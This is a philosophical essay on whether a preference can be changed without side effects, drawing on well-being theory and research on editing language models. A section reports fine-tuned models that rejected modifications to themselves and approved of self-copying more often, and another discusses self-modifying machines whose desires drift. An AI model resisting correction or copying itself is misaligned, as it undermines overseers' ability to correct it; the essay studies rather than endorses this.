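The argument gives Ruth no reason to accept or refuse the original offer, because preferring chocolate would not get her any more of what she now wants. The argument starts to matter if someone adds a prize. Suppose Leo will receive a bicycle if he comes to enjoy chocolate more, and he would lose 3 by changing. He should accept if the bicycle is worth 5 to him and refuse if it is worth 2. Macintosh allows for this, noting that a strong enough preference for keeping one's preferences can make changing them self-defeating.

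Suppose that a mother can save her child's life only by taking a pill that will make her indifferent to the child. If she wants the child to live more than she wants anything else, Macintosh's argument implies that she should take it. That seems right, although she also wants very much to go on loving the child. But it would be absurd to call this a change without side effects. The argument shows at most that changing a preference can be worthwhile despite its side effects.

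### Pills that bring desires into line with the world

According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires, with stronger desires counting for more. On this theory, she can improve her life by changing the world to fit her desires or by changing her desires to fit the world.

Dale Dorsey discusses the problem in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018). Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs only to take the last set of tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. She would get what she wanted either way, so the theory seems to imply that the two options are equally good for her. But Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

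In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change One's Desires as to Change the World?*, Heathwood (2024) answers yes. Heathwood suspects that three details make the pill look worse than it is: most people dislike mind-altering drugs, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut sounds like the greater achievement. Riesen's case has none of these complications. He must paint his new house white or grey, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. He now prefers white, but if he thought for longer he would prefer grey. It would be odd to tell him that thinking for longer was a mistake.

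Yu reaches the same conclusion about ice cream. A small child who wants chocolate can have it, or she can replace that desire with an equally strong one for vanilla and have vanilla. If she has no other relevant desires, she will be equally well off either way. The same is true of Ruth, at least while both flavours are equally easy to buy.

If they are not, the theory can favour the pill. Heathwood imagines Steven, who is too depressed to care about the weather. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, so he should obviously choose the drug that makes him prefer the cold.

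This reasoning is hard to limit to cases like Ruth's. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on well-being, describes a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. They have no unsatisfied desires and become lethargic, since there is nothing they want to change. The paper proposes that satisfying a desire adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more its object is worth wanting. Vanilla and chocolate are presumably about equally worth wanting, so Ruth could still swap them without loss, but nobody would gain much from coming to want the world's injustices. The drawback of this solution is that a person's own desires no longer settle what is good for her.

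### What existing attachments are owed

Yu defends the simpler theory by looking for desires that Faith's story leaves out. Faith probably wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, and to lead a meaningful life. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and her desire to keep that desire has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8. Taking the pill satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates her desire to keep the old one, for a total of 2. On this account, Faith's attachment to her original desire counts because she has a further desire to keep it, much as Leo has about vanilla.

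But a pill that brought enough satisfaction could outweigh that further desire. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a man devoted to his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that will remove all these attachments. In the adapted version, he will then want only to read about science, and he will be more satisfied with his life, even after subtracting the loss of what he cared about. The essay still argues that the pill could be worse for him if he would rather not take it. It recommends views on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy those.

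On such a view, Ruth has no complaint about the pill, since she still prefers whichever flavour she enjoys and continues to satisfy that preference. Leo, however, would have a complaint that no amount of new enjoyment of chocolate could outweigh, unless he already wanted more enjoyment. Such strong protection is much more plausible for a marriage than for an attachment to a flavour.

Dorsey's account also favours existing preferences. It bases Faith's self-interested reasons on what is good for her given the desires she has or will have without the pill. The pill would only change what counts as good for her, so on this account she has no self-interested reason to take it. Yu objects that people sometimes do have self-interested reasons to change their preferences. Someone who has never tried Burmese food may prefer Japanese food, but if she would love Burmese food once she tasted it, she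 has some reason to try it and so change her preference. A man who desperately wants to be taller but cannot be would be better off wanting to be the height he is.

Dorsey considers a version of this objection, suggested by David Sobel, about mere whims. If someone has a whim she cannot satisfy and could easily exchange it for one she can, why shouldn't she? One of Dorsey's replies is that a preference she would as soon lose as satisfy does not represent her values, so satisfying it does not make her life go well. Ruth's taste for vanilla may be a preference of this kind. If so, Dorsey can agree with Heathwood and Yu that the swap does her no harm, and their disagreement is about Faith.

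### Approval after the change

The surgeon could avoid Leo's objection by also changing his higher-order preference, so that he wakes up enjoying chocolate and glad that he does. Yu considers a pill that would do this to Faith. Besides making her want to be a pilot, it gives her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her old ambition. Her total with the pill is 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is less than 8. If the added desire had a strength of 6, the total would be 5 − 3 + 6 = 8, and Yu accepts that the two options would be equally good for her. With a strength of 7, taking the pill would be better for her. Whoever designs the pill can therefore make it good for Faith, by this measure, by strengthening the added desire.

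Voorhoeve shows that this problem is hard to avoid by choosing a different time from which to judge. Paul is a struggling artist who might become a successful banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now values his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. As a banker, he would value the banker's life at 1. If each life is judged by the preferences Paul has while living it, the change is an improvement from 0.8 to 1, but his present wish to remain an artist gets no weight. If both lives are judged by his present preferences, the change is a loss from 0.8 to 0.3, but those preferences would still override his new ones years after he had stopped holding them. *The Desire Machine* adds that relying on earlier desires would make almost any change look like a mistake, including the changes that come with growing up.

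Paul's later approval is poor evidence that nothing else about him changed, whether or not it is good evidence that his life is going well. Before his operation, Leo wanted to go on enjoying vanilla more. Suppose the surgeon visits him a month afterward and finds him delighted. If the operation had changed only his enjoyment, he would probably regret the loss. His delight suggests that the operation also changed his higher-order preference, which is a side effect.

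Some invented figures show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 10% of patients like Leo would come round to the change without any tampering, and that all of them would approve if the operation had altered their higher-order preference. If the surgeon began by thinking that the operation was as likely as not to have altered it, Leo's approval should raise that probability to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

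Bruno would also approve, but he would do so because he now wanted chocolate, so his approval would not show what else the surgeon had done. Ruth is still indifferent, as expected if the operation affected only her taste, but a drug that made her indifferent to everything would produce the same answer.

Later approval of a changed preference deserves more weight when the person could easily have disapproved. Someone who tries Burmese food may hate it, so if she is glad she tried it, she has learned something about the food. Approval deserves less weight when a drug guarantees it, because the person could not have disapproved.

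Approval given before the change avoids the problem, since the procedure cannot have produced it. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Noggle describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. He conditions himself until he does, and Noggle expects most people to regard the new desire as authentically his. But earlier approval can also be suspect. Thalberg asks what becomes of a person's autonomy when the attitude he acts on comes from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or brain surgery, and Hansel's wish to be a better worker could have such a history. His approval also does not guarantee that the conditioning will affect only his working hours. He might become unable to stop thinking about work at weekends, and the same conditioning might have stopped him from minding.

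## What "no other effect" could mean

If Hansel's conditioning made him keener to work but also spoiled his weekends, it clearly had a side effect. Ruth's case is less clear. After her operation she believes that she prefers chocolate, has stopped buying pie and has a small scar. One person might count all three as side effects, and another only the scar. To settle this, they would have to agree on what to compare the result with and which differences to count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same division for artificial agents that should avoid disrupting their surroundings. It measures side effects by choosing a baseline state and a way to calculate deviation from it.

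### Compared with what?

An effect of the operation is a difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. A comparison of Ruth before and after the operation can include changes the operation didn't cause. If she catches a cold and quarrels with her landlord in the following month, the surgeon probably caused neither. The comparison can also miss effects. If Ruth was about to stop liking strawberry and the operation prevented that, she would like it as much as before, but only because of the operation.

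"Otherwise" could mean that Ruth never went to the clinic. Then the effects include the fee, the anaesthetic, the scar and her memory of the day. It could also mean that she had a sham operation, with the same incision but no change to her preference. Both cases then share those effects, and they differ only in the consequences of the new preference. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) draws a similar distinction between an artificial agent that does nothing and one that nobody ever deployed, since an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. To decide whether to accept the offer, Ruth should compare the operation with staying at home. The sham operation is the better baseline for asking whether a preference can change alone.

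An experiment on language models shows how much the baseline matters. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers gave models beliefs about themselves through fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's internal numbers. Models that learned to believe they were unlovable expected only slightly worse treatment from others than models given other beliefs did. Confidence and giving up on hard problems depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, regardless of the specific belief. A change in confidence would therefore look like an effect of believing oneself unlovable if the baseline were an untrained model, but not if it were a model that had learned some other negative belief.

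The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning itself caused the changes in behaviour. They reproduced the effects without it in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The two exceptions were competence tasks in a single model, where only fine-tuning produced the effect, so the procedure itself may have contributed to those results.

Researchers can copy a language model and train only one copy, but nobody can observe Ruth both with and without the operation. The usual substitute is to randomly assign many patients to a real or sham operation and compare the averages. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that holding other possible causes fixed is realistic only for groups, and that findings about groups do not support conclusions about individuals. If the operation made half the patients more generous and the other half less generous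 by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though every patient had changed.

### Five standards

Each standard below compares what happens after the operation with the chosen baseline. Except for the world standard, which allows no other changes, they all allow any change that the target itself makes unavoidable, such as Ruth's new preference for chocolate over a gamble on vanilla.

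- The world standard: the two courses of events are alike in every detail, now and later, except that Ruth prefers chocolate in one and vanilla in the other.
- The mind standard: all of Ruth's other mental states are the same, including her beliefs, memories, feelings and other preferences.
- The intrinsic-preference standard: every other preference that Ruth holds for its own sake has the same direction and strength.
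- The choice standard: Ruth chooses the same from every menu on which flavour is not at stake, meaning that the options all have the same flavour or none of them has one.
- The reasons standard: neither Ruth nor anyone else has reason to care about any remaining difference.

The standards run roughly from strictest to most lenient, but only meeting the world standard guarantees meeting all the others. An operation could give Ruth a new belief that changes her choices without changing anything she wants for its own sake. It would then meet the intrinsic-preference standard but fail the choice standard. If Ruth shares a tub with her brother, her switch to chocolate could spoil his dessert even if nothing else in her mind had changed, so the operation would meet the mind standard but fail the reasons standard.

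### A preference that affects nothing

Ruth's preference presumably depends on her brain, so some of her neurons must differ too. Even if we count those neurons as part of the target, a change can meet the world standard only if the new preference never affects anything. It is hard to see how something with no effects could be a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), if Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, feel an urge for it if she can't have it yet, enjoy the thought of it and find her mind returning to it.

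Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On other theories, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure, to attend to reasons for having the thing, or to learn from getting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists identify a preference by its role, for example in motivating action. If Ruth's supposed preference for chocolate could never influence what she did, felt, noticed or learned, it would not count as a preference on any of these accounts.

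One objection is that a disposition may never show itself. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have its dispositions without ever behaving in any particular way. Suppose Ruth dies in her sleep on the night after the operation, without having thought about ice cream. Then she preferred chocolate for several hours, and the preference affected nothing.

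The objection is correct, but it barely helps the surgeon. A preference must be able to affect something, but it need not actually do so. A change could therefore meet the world standard by luck, if nothing ever triggered the new preference. The surgeon could make this more likely by keeping Ruth away from ice cream, but that would be another difference in the world.

A cleverer clinic might fit an implant that detects ice cream menus and restores Ruth's old preference until she has finished ordering. Philosophers call similar devices finks. One example is a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. David Lewis's account implies that the wire is live until then, because it has an internal property that would make it conduct if it kept that property for long enough. By the same reasoning, Ruth prefers chocolate between menus. Choi and Gundersen would probably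 reply that, with the implant in place, she is not disposed to choose chocolate. Either way, the clinic fails to change only her preference, because it has also added an implant.

Some philosophers deny that desires must involve dispositions to act. *Whimsical Desires* defends this view with examples of desires that no action could help to satisfy. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that cannot act at all but would be pleased by some things and displeased by others, and says they would seem to have desires. These examples count against defining preference by action alone, but they do not make the world standard defensible, because Strawson's creatures still have feelings and Ruth can easily choose which flavour she eats.

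Even if a change met the world standard, nobody could show that it had. To confirm that Ruth now prefers chocolate, somebody would have to ask her, offer her a choice or scan her brain, and her answer, her choice or the scan would be another difference.

### Does Ruth know what she prefers?

Under the mind standard, effects on ice cream parlours and scanners don't count, but self-knowledge is still a problem. Before the operation, Ruth correctly believes that she prefers vanilla. The operation must either change this belief too, which is a second change in her mind, or leave it alone, which makes her wrong about her own preference.

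Strictly speaking, leaving Ruth's belief that she prefers vanilla unchanged does meet the standard, even though the belief is now false. But the belief would not last. Ruth would order vanilla, try a friend's chocolate and notice that she would rather have had that. The surgeon could preserve her old belief only by interfering with how she learns from experience, which would be a much worse side effect. Preferring chocolate may also include being ready to say so, in which case a woman who sincerely insists that she prefers vanilla has not fully acquired the new preference.

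Changing the belief as well leads to further changes. Ruth remembers enjoying vanilla last week and choosing it over chocolate. To reconcile this memory with her new belief, she must think either that her taste has changed or that she was mistaken last week. She will also expect to order something different tomorrow, and she may tell her brother to buy a different birthday cake.

A changed belief about oneself can also have less predictable effects, at least in language models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to give models descriptions of what they are. Even descriptions that mentioned no preferences or goals changed the preferences the models stated. Some of the fine-tuned models rejected modifications to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the original models did. The researchers did not test whether the models would act on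 these statements, and "I prefer chocolate" is a much more modest self-description than the ones they used. Still, a surgeon could not assume that updating Ruth's view of herself would affect nothing else.

The dilemma applies only to agents who have beliefs about their preferences. A baby can prefer one taste to another without having any beliefs about that preference, so changing it need not make any of the baby's beliefs false. The same is true of an adult who hasn't noticed a preference.

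In Ruth's case, a natural reply is that the mind standard should allow whatever follows rationally from the target. If a woman moved to Leeds, nobody would call her new belief that she lived there a side effect. Under the revised standard, the only other things in Ruth's mind that may differ are those she would rationally change once she had the new preference and noticed it. This allows for the changes in her belief about herself and her plans for tomorrow.

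The revision is sensible, but it allows many other changes. Bruno makes only vanilla, so if he comes to want chocolate and still thinks people should eat what they sell, he has good reason to change his whole business. If Leo learns that he has lost the taste he wanted to keep, he may rationally grieve and never trust a surgeon again. More than one response is also often rational, as when Ruth had to rank strawberry above vanilla and could revise either of two other comparisons. The revised standard would rule out a sudden fear of dogs, but it would not ensure that Ruth's mind had changed only a little.

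To show that a change met even the revised standard, one would have to survey everything in Ruth's mind. (If strong holism about attitudes were true, the survey would be pointless, since every attitude would have changed.) Eronen argues that psychological interventions are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. If so, the surgeon should expect to have changed something else, and needs evidence to think otherwise.

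### Wants, choices and reasons to care

An operation that makes chocolate taste better can easily meet the intrinsic-preference standard if Ruth eats ice cream only for the pleasure of it. The standard is harder to meet if she values the tastes themselves, because chocolate cake and cocoa taste of chocolate too. An operation that also made her prefer chocolate cake to lemon cake for its own sake would fail. The surgeon would have to confine the change to ice cream, which is conceivable, since plenty of people love coffee ice cream and can't stand coffee.

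The intrinsic-preference standard does not cover beliefs. A hypnotist who convinced Ruth that vanilla had once made her ill could meet it, as long as the things she wanted for their own sake stayed the same. The standard is also hard to test, since a choice rarely reveals whether a person wants something for itself. An experimenter could change Ruth's beliefs about the consequences of a choice and see whether her preference changed. If she avoids red wine only because of migraines, she should start drinking it again if given a pill that prevents them. But this inference, like any inference from behaviour to wants, assumes something about how her wants produce her choices.

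The choice standard avoids that problem because it concerns only the choices themselves. Economists describe an agent's choices with a choice function *C*. For any menu *B*, *C*(*B*) contains the options that the agent has not ruled out. If *C* describes Ruth without the operation and *C\** describes her with it, the standard requires

*C\**(*B*) = *C*(*B*)

for every menu *B* on which flavour is not at stake. Adding the same amount to the value of chocolate everywhere meets this requirement even if Ruth stops ordering pie, because she would still take pie on a menu that offered only vanilla.

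Twenty options that have nothing to do with flavour make 1,048,555 menus of two or more to check. If Ruth's choices follow a complete and transitive ranking, an experimenter can predict all of them from her choices from the 190 possible pairs. But people's choices sometimes depend on what else is available. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes it if there is also an orange. An experimenter who offered Ruth only pairs could therefore miss a change in how politeness affects her choices.

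The choice standard also leaves out anything that does not affect choice. Leo could choose exactly as before from every menu without ice cream and still be miserable about his lost taste. On the revealed preference view, an account of his preferences can be complete without mentioning that misery, but anyone who sides with Hausman will want to know how he feels.

Under the reasons standard, Leo's misery would count as an effect, and so would his brother no longer getting vanilla. Differences such as which tub the shop empties first would not. If Ruth lives alone, pays the same for both flavours and has no attachment to either, a change in her taste could plausibly meet the standard, at least if the comparison is with a sham operation. If the comparison is with staying at home, the scar and the fee would also count as effects.

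There is some dispute about what people have reason to care about. If desires ground reasons, as Sobel suggests for matters of taste, an operation can also change which differences matter. Leo has reason to care about losing his liking for vanilla, but a drug that removed his attachment to it might also remove that reason. The standard should therefore count anything the patient has reason to care about either before or after the operation. Otherwise, a surgeon could pass the test by tampering with the patient's concerns.

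"No other effect" also needs a limit on how far ahead to look. Over decades, standing in a different queue could lead Ruth to meet different people and perhaps marry one of them. The marriage would matter, but no surgeon could rule it out. A workable version would cover only differences that someone could reasonably foresee. No experiment could establish that a change met this standard, because someone would still have to judge which observed differences mattered.

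### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an experimenter picks *n* choices at random from those in which flavour is not at stake, and the operation has changed none of them. Some side effects may still have escaped the sample. If the operation changes a proportion *p* of all such choices, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

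(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%. At ten seconds a question, Ruth would need more than eight hours to answer them. If she makes 200 such choices a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a changed choice every five days on average. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the experimenter would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 3,000 tests.

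The calculation applies only to the kinds of choice in the sample. Suppose that 1% of Ruth's choices concern desserts and that the operation has changed a fifth of those. Among 3,000 choices drawn from her whole life, about 30 would be about desserts, and the chance of missing the change would be about 0.25%. Thirty questions about desserts alone would do slightly better, missing it only 0.12% of the time. If the experimenter asked only about jobs and mayors, even a million questions would not reveal the change.

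The same thing happens when researchers edit language models. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited models to stop them from reciting particular passages. After single edits with their main method, scores on general tasks moved by less than 0.4 percentage points. But the edits worked by making certain words less likely, and other sentences need those words too. Among the predictions in such sentences that the model had originally got right, the edits damaged 19.31%. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts shift more when they share wording with an edit.

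Finding no side effects from single changes is also weak evidence that several changes together will have none. Hakimi and colleagues made 100 edits to one model without undoing any. The model's perplexity, which rises as it gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 16.59 before the edits. On average, it had risen by only 1.30 after 50 edits but by 52.88 after 100. The final rise ranged from 1.51 to 107.65, depending on the order of the edits.

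Testing a person is harder than testing a model because people are inconsistent. Ruth might answer some questions differently on Tuesday than on Monday even without an operation. An experimenter would therefore almost always see some changes, and would have to check whether she changed more answers than patients who had the sham operation.

### Measuring side effects in edited models

Researchers who edit facts in language models call the absence of side effects "locality". *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines an edit as local if the model answers questions unrelated to the edited fact exactly as it did before. This matches the choice standard, except that it compares answers instead of choices.

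Edits often do badly by this measure when there are many of them. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, made 3,000 factual edits to each of two models. On a standard set of invented facts, their method kept more predictions on unrelated prompts than any other method they tried, with 44.75% kept in one model and 29.45% in the other. In the first model, two other methods made the intended edits just as reliably but kept less than 2% of those predictions. On an easier set of questions, the new method kept 86.47% and 78.50%.

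The edits did less damage to general ability. The first model's average score on tasks such as mathematics and translation fell only from 62.11 to 60.77. Someone who used it mainly for such tasks might think the edits nearly met the reasons standard, though anyone who asked about one of the altered facts would disagree.

An edit can also change the probability of an answer without changing which answer the model gives. Jeong and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment before and after the edits. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if all the probabilities are the same. This is a stricter version of the choice standard because it counts changes too small to alter the answer.

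Their method also accounts for the fact that making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, since probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose Ruth chooses vanilla 60% of the time, chocolate 20%, strawberry 15% and pistachio 5%, and the surgeon raises chocolate to 60%. The other flavours should then share the remaining 40% in their old proportions, which gives vanilla 30%, strawberry 7.5% and pistachio 2.5%. Jeong and colleagues train the model to keep the alternatives close to such proportions, and they stop raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. This seems to have a drawback, because in the first model the new facts carried over to rephrased questions less often than with the rival methods, as if Ruth preferred chocolate only when the menu used that exact word.

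Other researchers try to distinguish the changes that should follow from an edit and those that should not. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records, as an example. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and the sibling of the label's founder. Facts about Prince unrelated to siblings should stay the same. This is close to the mind standard with rational consequences allowed.

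*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of change. The positive ripple rate is the share of related facts that update as they should. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model had right before the edit and gets wrong afterwards. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, a fairly small model, the positive rate averaged 62.53% and the negative rate 64.74%, so an edit was about as likely to spoil a nearby fact that should have stayed the same as to update one that should have changed. The tests covered facts close to the edited one, so the rates do not describe the model's knowledge as a whole.

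Measures of what happens inside a model come closest to the original mind standard. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a test that breaks part of a model's internal activity into features that each respond to some pattern in the text. After an edit, the researchers run the model on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and score how far the effects stay within the features they meant to change. A score of 1 means only those features changed, and a score near 0 means the edit disturbed many others. The score covers only features the researchers' tools have found, so an edit that scores 1 could still have caused changes they didn't detect.

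*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) edits a small model by hand to make it favour the letter "o" in emoticons. It measures the unintended changes in the model's predictions separately for the 20 tokens on either side of the relevant spot and for the rest of the text. These changes matter more as the push towards "o" gets stronger, so the paper plots them against the strength of the push. A surgeon deciding how strongly Ruth should prefer chocolate could use a similar graph.

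In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) estimate where side effects are likely before making a change, based on how similarly a model represents two facts at one of its middle layers. They then edit one fact and measure how far the model's output shifts when they ask about the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and shift was between about 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs of facts in the same order.

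Some of these links cross subjects. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship overlapped strongly with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of shifts. In their layer-by-layer analysis, the correlations were lower for one model, Llama 3, at about 0.62 to 0.71. A correlation also does not show that the overlap causes the side effects.

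Side effects also depend on which part of the model an editor changes. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compares 294 internal units in a model whose units can behave almost like switches. Edits to units that were nearly always fully on or fully off had very small effects elsewhere. Edits to units that were usually in between typically had effects about 370 times as large, even though the researchers matched the edits for how well they achieved their purpose.

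## What machine ethics says about agents that edit their desires

A machine that can rewrite its own program could change its preferences without the surgeon Ruth needs. Philosophers and computer scientists were discussing such machines long before anyone edited a fact in a language model. They asked whether a machine could predict the effects of an edit to its own desires, and whether it would ever agree to one.

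### Precise tools without precise knowledge

In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) asks when people would be justified in stopping an intelligent machine from rewriting itself, for the machine's own good. People can already alter their brains with drugs and surgery, but these tools are crude and nobody knows exactly where to apply them. Suber expects precise tools to arrive long before precise knowledge, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding it.

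An intelligent machine could probably change any line of its code exactly, but at first its mind would be about as complex as a human one and so about as hard to understand. It could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but editing itself to make funnier jokes would take a lot of trial and error, which is as dangerous in one's own code as in brain surgery. A taste for chocolate is presumably more like a sense of humour than like memory size, because no single line of code obviously controls it.

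A misplaced parenthesis could leave the machine unable to understand the damage, let alone undo it. Other mistakes would change what it wants. Suber imagines a machine that operates on itself to cure its migraines but makes a mistake. It still finds migraines unbearable, but now it can't stop bringing them on. Another machine tries to become less narcissistic and ends up pursuing its own interests at other people's expense, even through violence.

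A machine might revise its code to satisfy desire A and, as a side effect, acquire desire B. Revising its code again to satisfy B could then give it desire C. Suber sees no reason why this series should end, or why the machine could not acquire desires it would once have found abhorrent.

Even rare side effects would add up. Suppose each revision has a 2% chance of changing some desire that the machine meant to keep, independently of the other revisions. After 50 revisions, the chance that at least one such desire has changed is

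1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The machine may not correct the error either, because it will use the changed desire to choose its next revision.

Suber has few objections to this series as long as the machine consents to each step and harms nobody else. Many sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. Suber allows an exception in a footnote: if desire B came from amateur self-surgery, the machine's consent to the next step may rest on a mistake. That exception seems to cover most of the series, since B was an unintended side effect. Consent also bears only on whether outsiders may interfere, and a machine could agree to every step and still change far more than it intended.

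A machine's desires about its own desires do not reliably protect it. Once it knew which code to change, it could delete a craving it wished it didn't have, without the struggle a human addict faces. But Suber points out it would do this only if the wish were stronger than the craving. If the craving were stronger, the machine might delete the wish instead.

### Backups and copies

Unlike Ruth, a machine could also keep a backup of itself. If it authorized its own restoration in advance and clearly specified what would count as a botched edit, then restoring it would respect its wishes. The case is harder if the machine is competent after the edit and likes its new desires. Suber compares restoring the backup in that case to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim.

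The machine could instead give an edit a time limit, so that any damage to itself would end when the edit expired, but any harm it had done to other people in the meantime would remain. Suber suggests that it should experiment only when it can't hurt anyone, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens.

A third possibility is to test the edit on a copy. If the original, Hal 1.0, dislikes the result, it can erase the copy, Hal 1.1. But Hal 1.1 may be a person too, and may think Hal 1.0 is the one to erase. Suber concludes that the ethics of murder would then matter more than the ethics of self-modification.

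A copy is also useful to anyone who wants an isolated change, because they can compare the edited mind with Hal 1.0, the same mind without the edit. This comparison is impossible for Ruth. But neither a copy nor a backup would help with a side effect that nobody thought to look for.

### Does precise editing require understanding?

In a later online discussion of Suber's essay, one reader doubted that the tools for editing preferences could exist before anyone knew what the edits would do. The reader argued that preferences are so complicated that anyone who could manipulate them precisely would have little left to learn about them.

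Suber seems to use "precision" to mean that a machine can change its code exactly as it intends, while the reader seems to mean that it can change its preferences exactly as it intends. The second kind does require knowing how the preferences depend on the code. A machine can have the first kind without the second. For example, engineers can set every number inside a language model to any value they like, but their edits to single facts have damaged other answers they meant to preserve.

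Knowing how to change one preference is not enough to predict the side effects, because they also depend on the person's other preferences. A surgeon might know exactly how to make Ruth value chocolate more and still not foresee that she will stop ordering pie.

The reader also thought that few people would modify themselves unless they were confident of the result, and that an accidental change would not matter much because they would be glad of it afterwards. The first point is somewhat reassuring about people, but less so about a machine with strong incentives to experiment. The second is weak because the change itself would have produced their approval.

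### A mind in two parts

*Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (J. Storrs Hall, 2011) uses a simple model of an artificial mind with two parts, a world model and a utility function. The world model contains everything the machine knows about the world, and the machine uses it to plan and to predict the effects of its actions. The utility function ranks states of the world and so determines which goals the machine pursues.

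An isolated change looks easy in such a mind. An engineer who wants the machine to prefer chocolate raises the value of states in which it eats chocolate and leaves alone the world model, which contains its beliefs about cocoa, pie and the weather. According to Hall, programs for limited domains such as chess have this structure. A programmer can raise the value a chess program assigns to bishops without changing its rule that they move diagonally.

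The division solves only some of the problems. The engineer still has to decide how strongly the machine should prefer chocolate and whether it should do so even with pie. If the world model includes a description of the machine's own tastes, that description is now out of date. The machine's other beliefs may also end up different, since a machine that goes to different cafés will see different things.

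Hall warns that the workings of any practical AI will be "intertwined, heuristic, and partial", like those of a human mind. But he recommends building machines as close to the model as possible, because an agent that does not act as if it had a coherent utility function can, like Ruth with her circular preferences, accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards.

That is a good reason to want consistent choices, but a machine that makes them may not contain a utility function that anyone can edit. The theorems that connect consistent preferences with utilities establish only that suitable numbers exist, not that any part of the machine stores them. A machine could choose with perfect consistency and still have no stored value for "chocolate" that an engineer could change to 12.

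The human brain also seems less tidy than Hall's model. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, review evidence that it values things in at least two ways. A habit system favours whatever brought rewards before, while a goal-directed system probably represents the results a person wants. If a surgeon changed only the goal-directed system, Ruth might plan to order chocolate and then ask for vanilla out of habit. The brain may also work out a food's value from the values of its properties, much as in Dietrich and List's account, so it would be hard to change the value of one food without affecting others.

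Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the goal-directed system might contain something like a hidden, consistent utility function, which the other systems obscure. If it does, that function would be a natural target for Ruth's surgeon. But this is a conjecture, and changing the function would not change her habits.

### Would anyone choose to want ice cream?

Muehlhauser and Helm's paper is mainly about how to give a very powerful AI goals whose results people would welcome. They think current human values are too complex to write down, partly because people do not know their own desires. In one study they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Someone who knows their own desires this poorly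 could easily edit the wrong one.

Muehlhauser and Helm propose using the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have, rather than their current values. These values might have the advantage of being simpler. For example, they ask whether a person would still want regular helpings of ice cream if she could choose her preferences instead of accepting the ones evolution and culture gave her.

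They do not answer the question, and the answer probably depends on the agent's other preferences, since nobody can choose preferences without using others. If Ruth cares most about pleasure, she has a good reason to go on wanting ice cream. If she cares more about her health, she might get rid of the desire. Whether to keep the desire is a bigger decision than whether to swap vanilla for chocolate, because the swap would still leave her with a dessert she enjoys.

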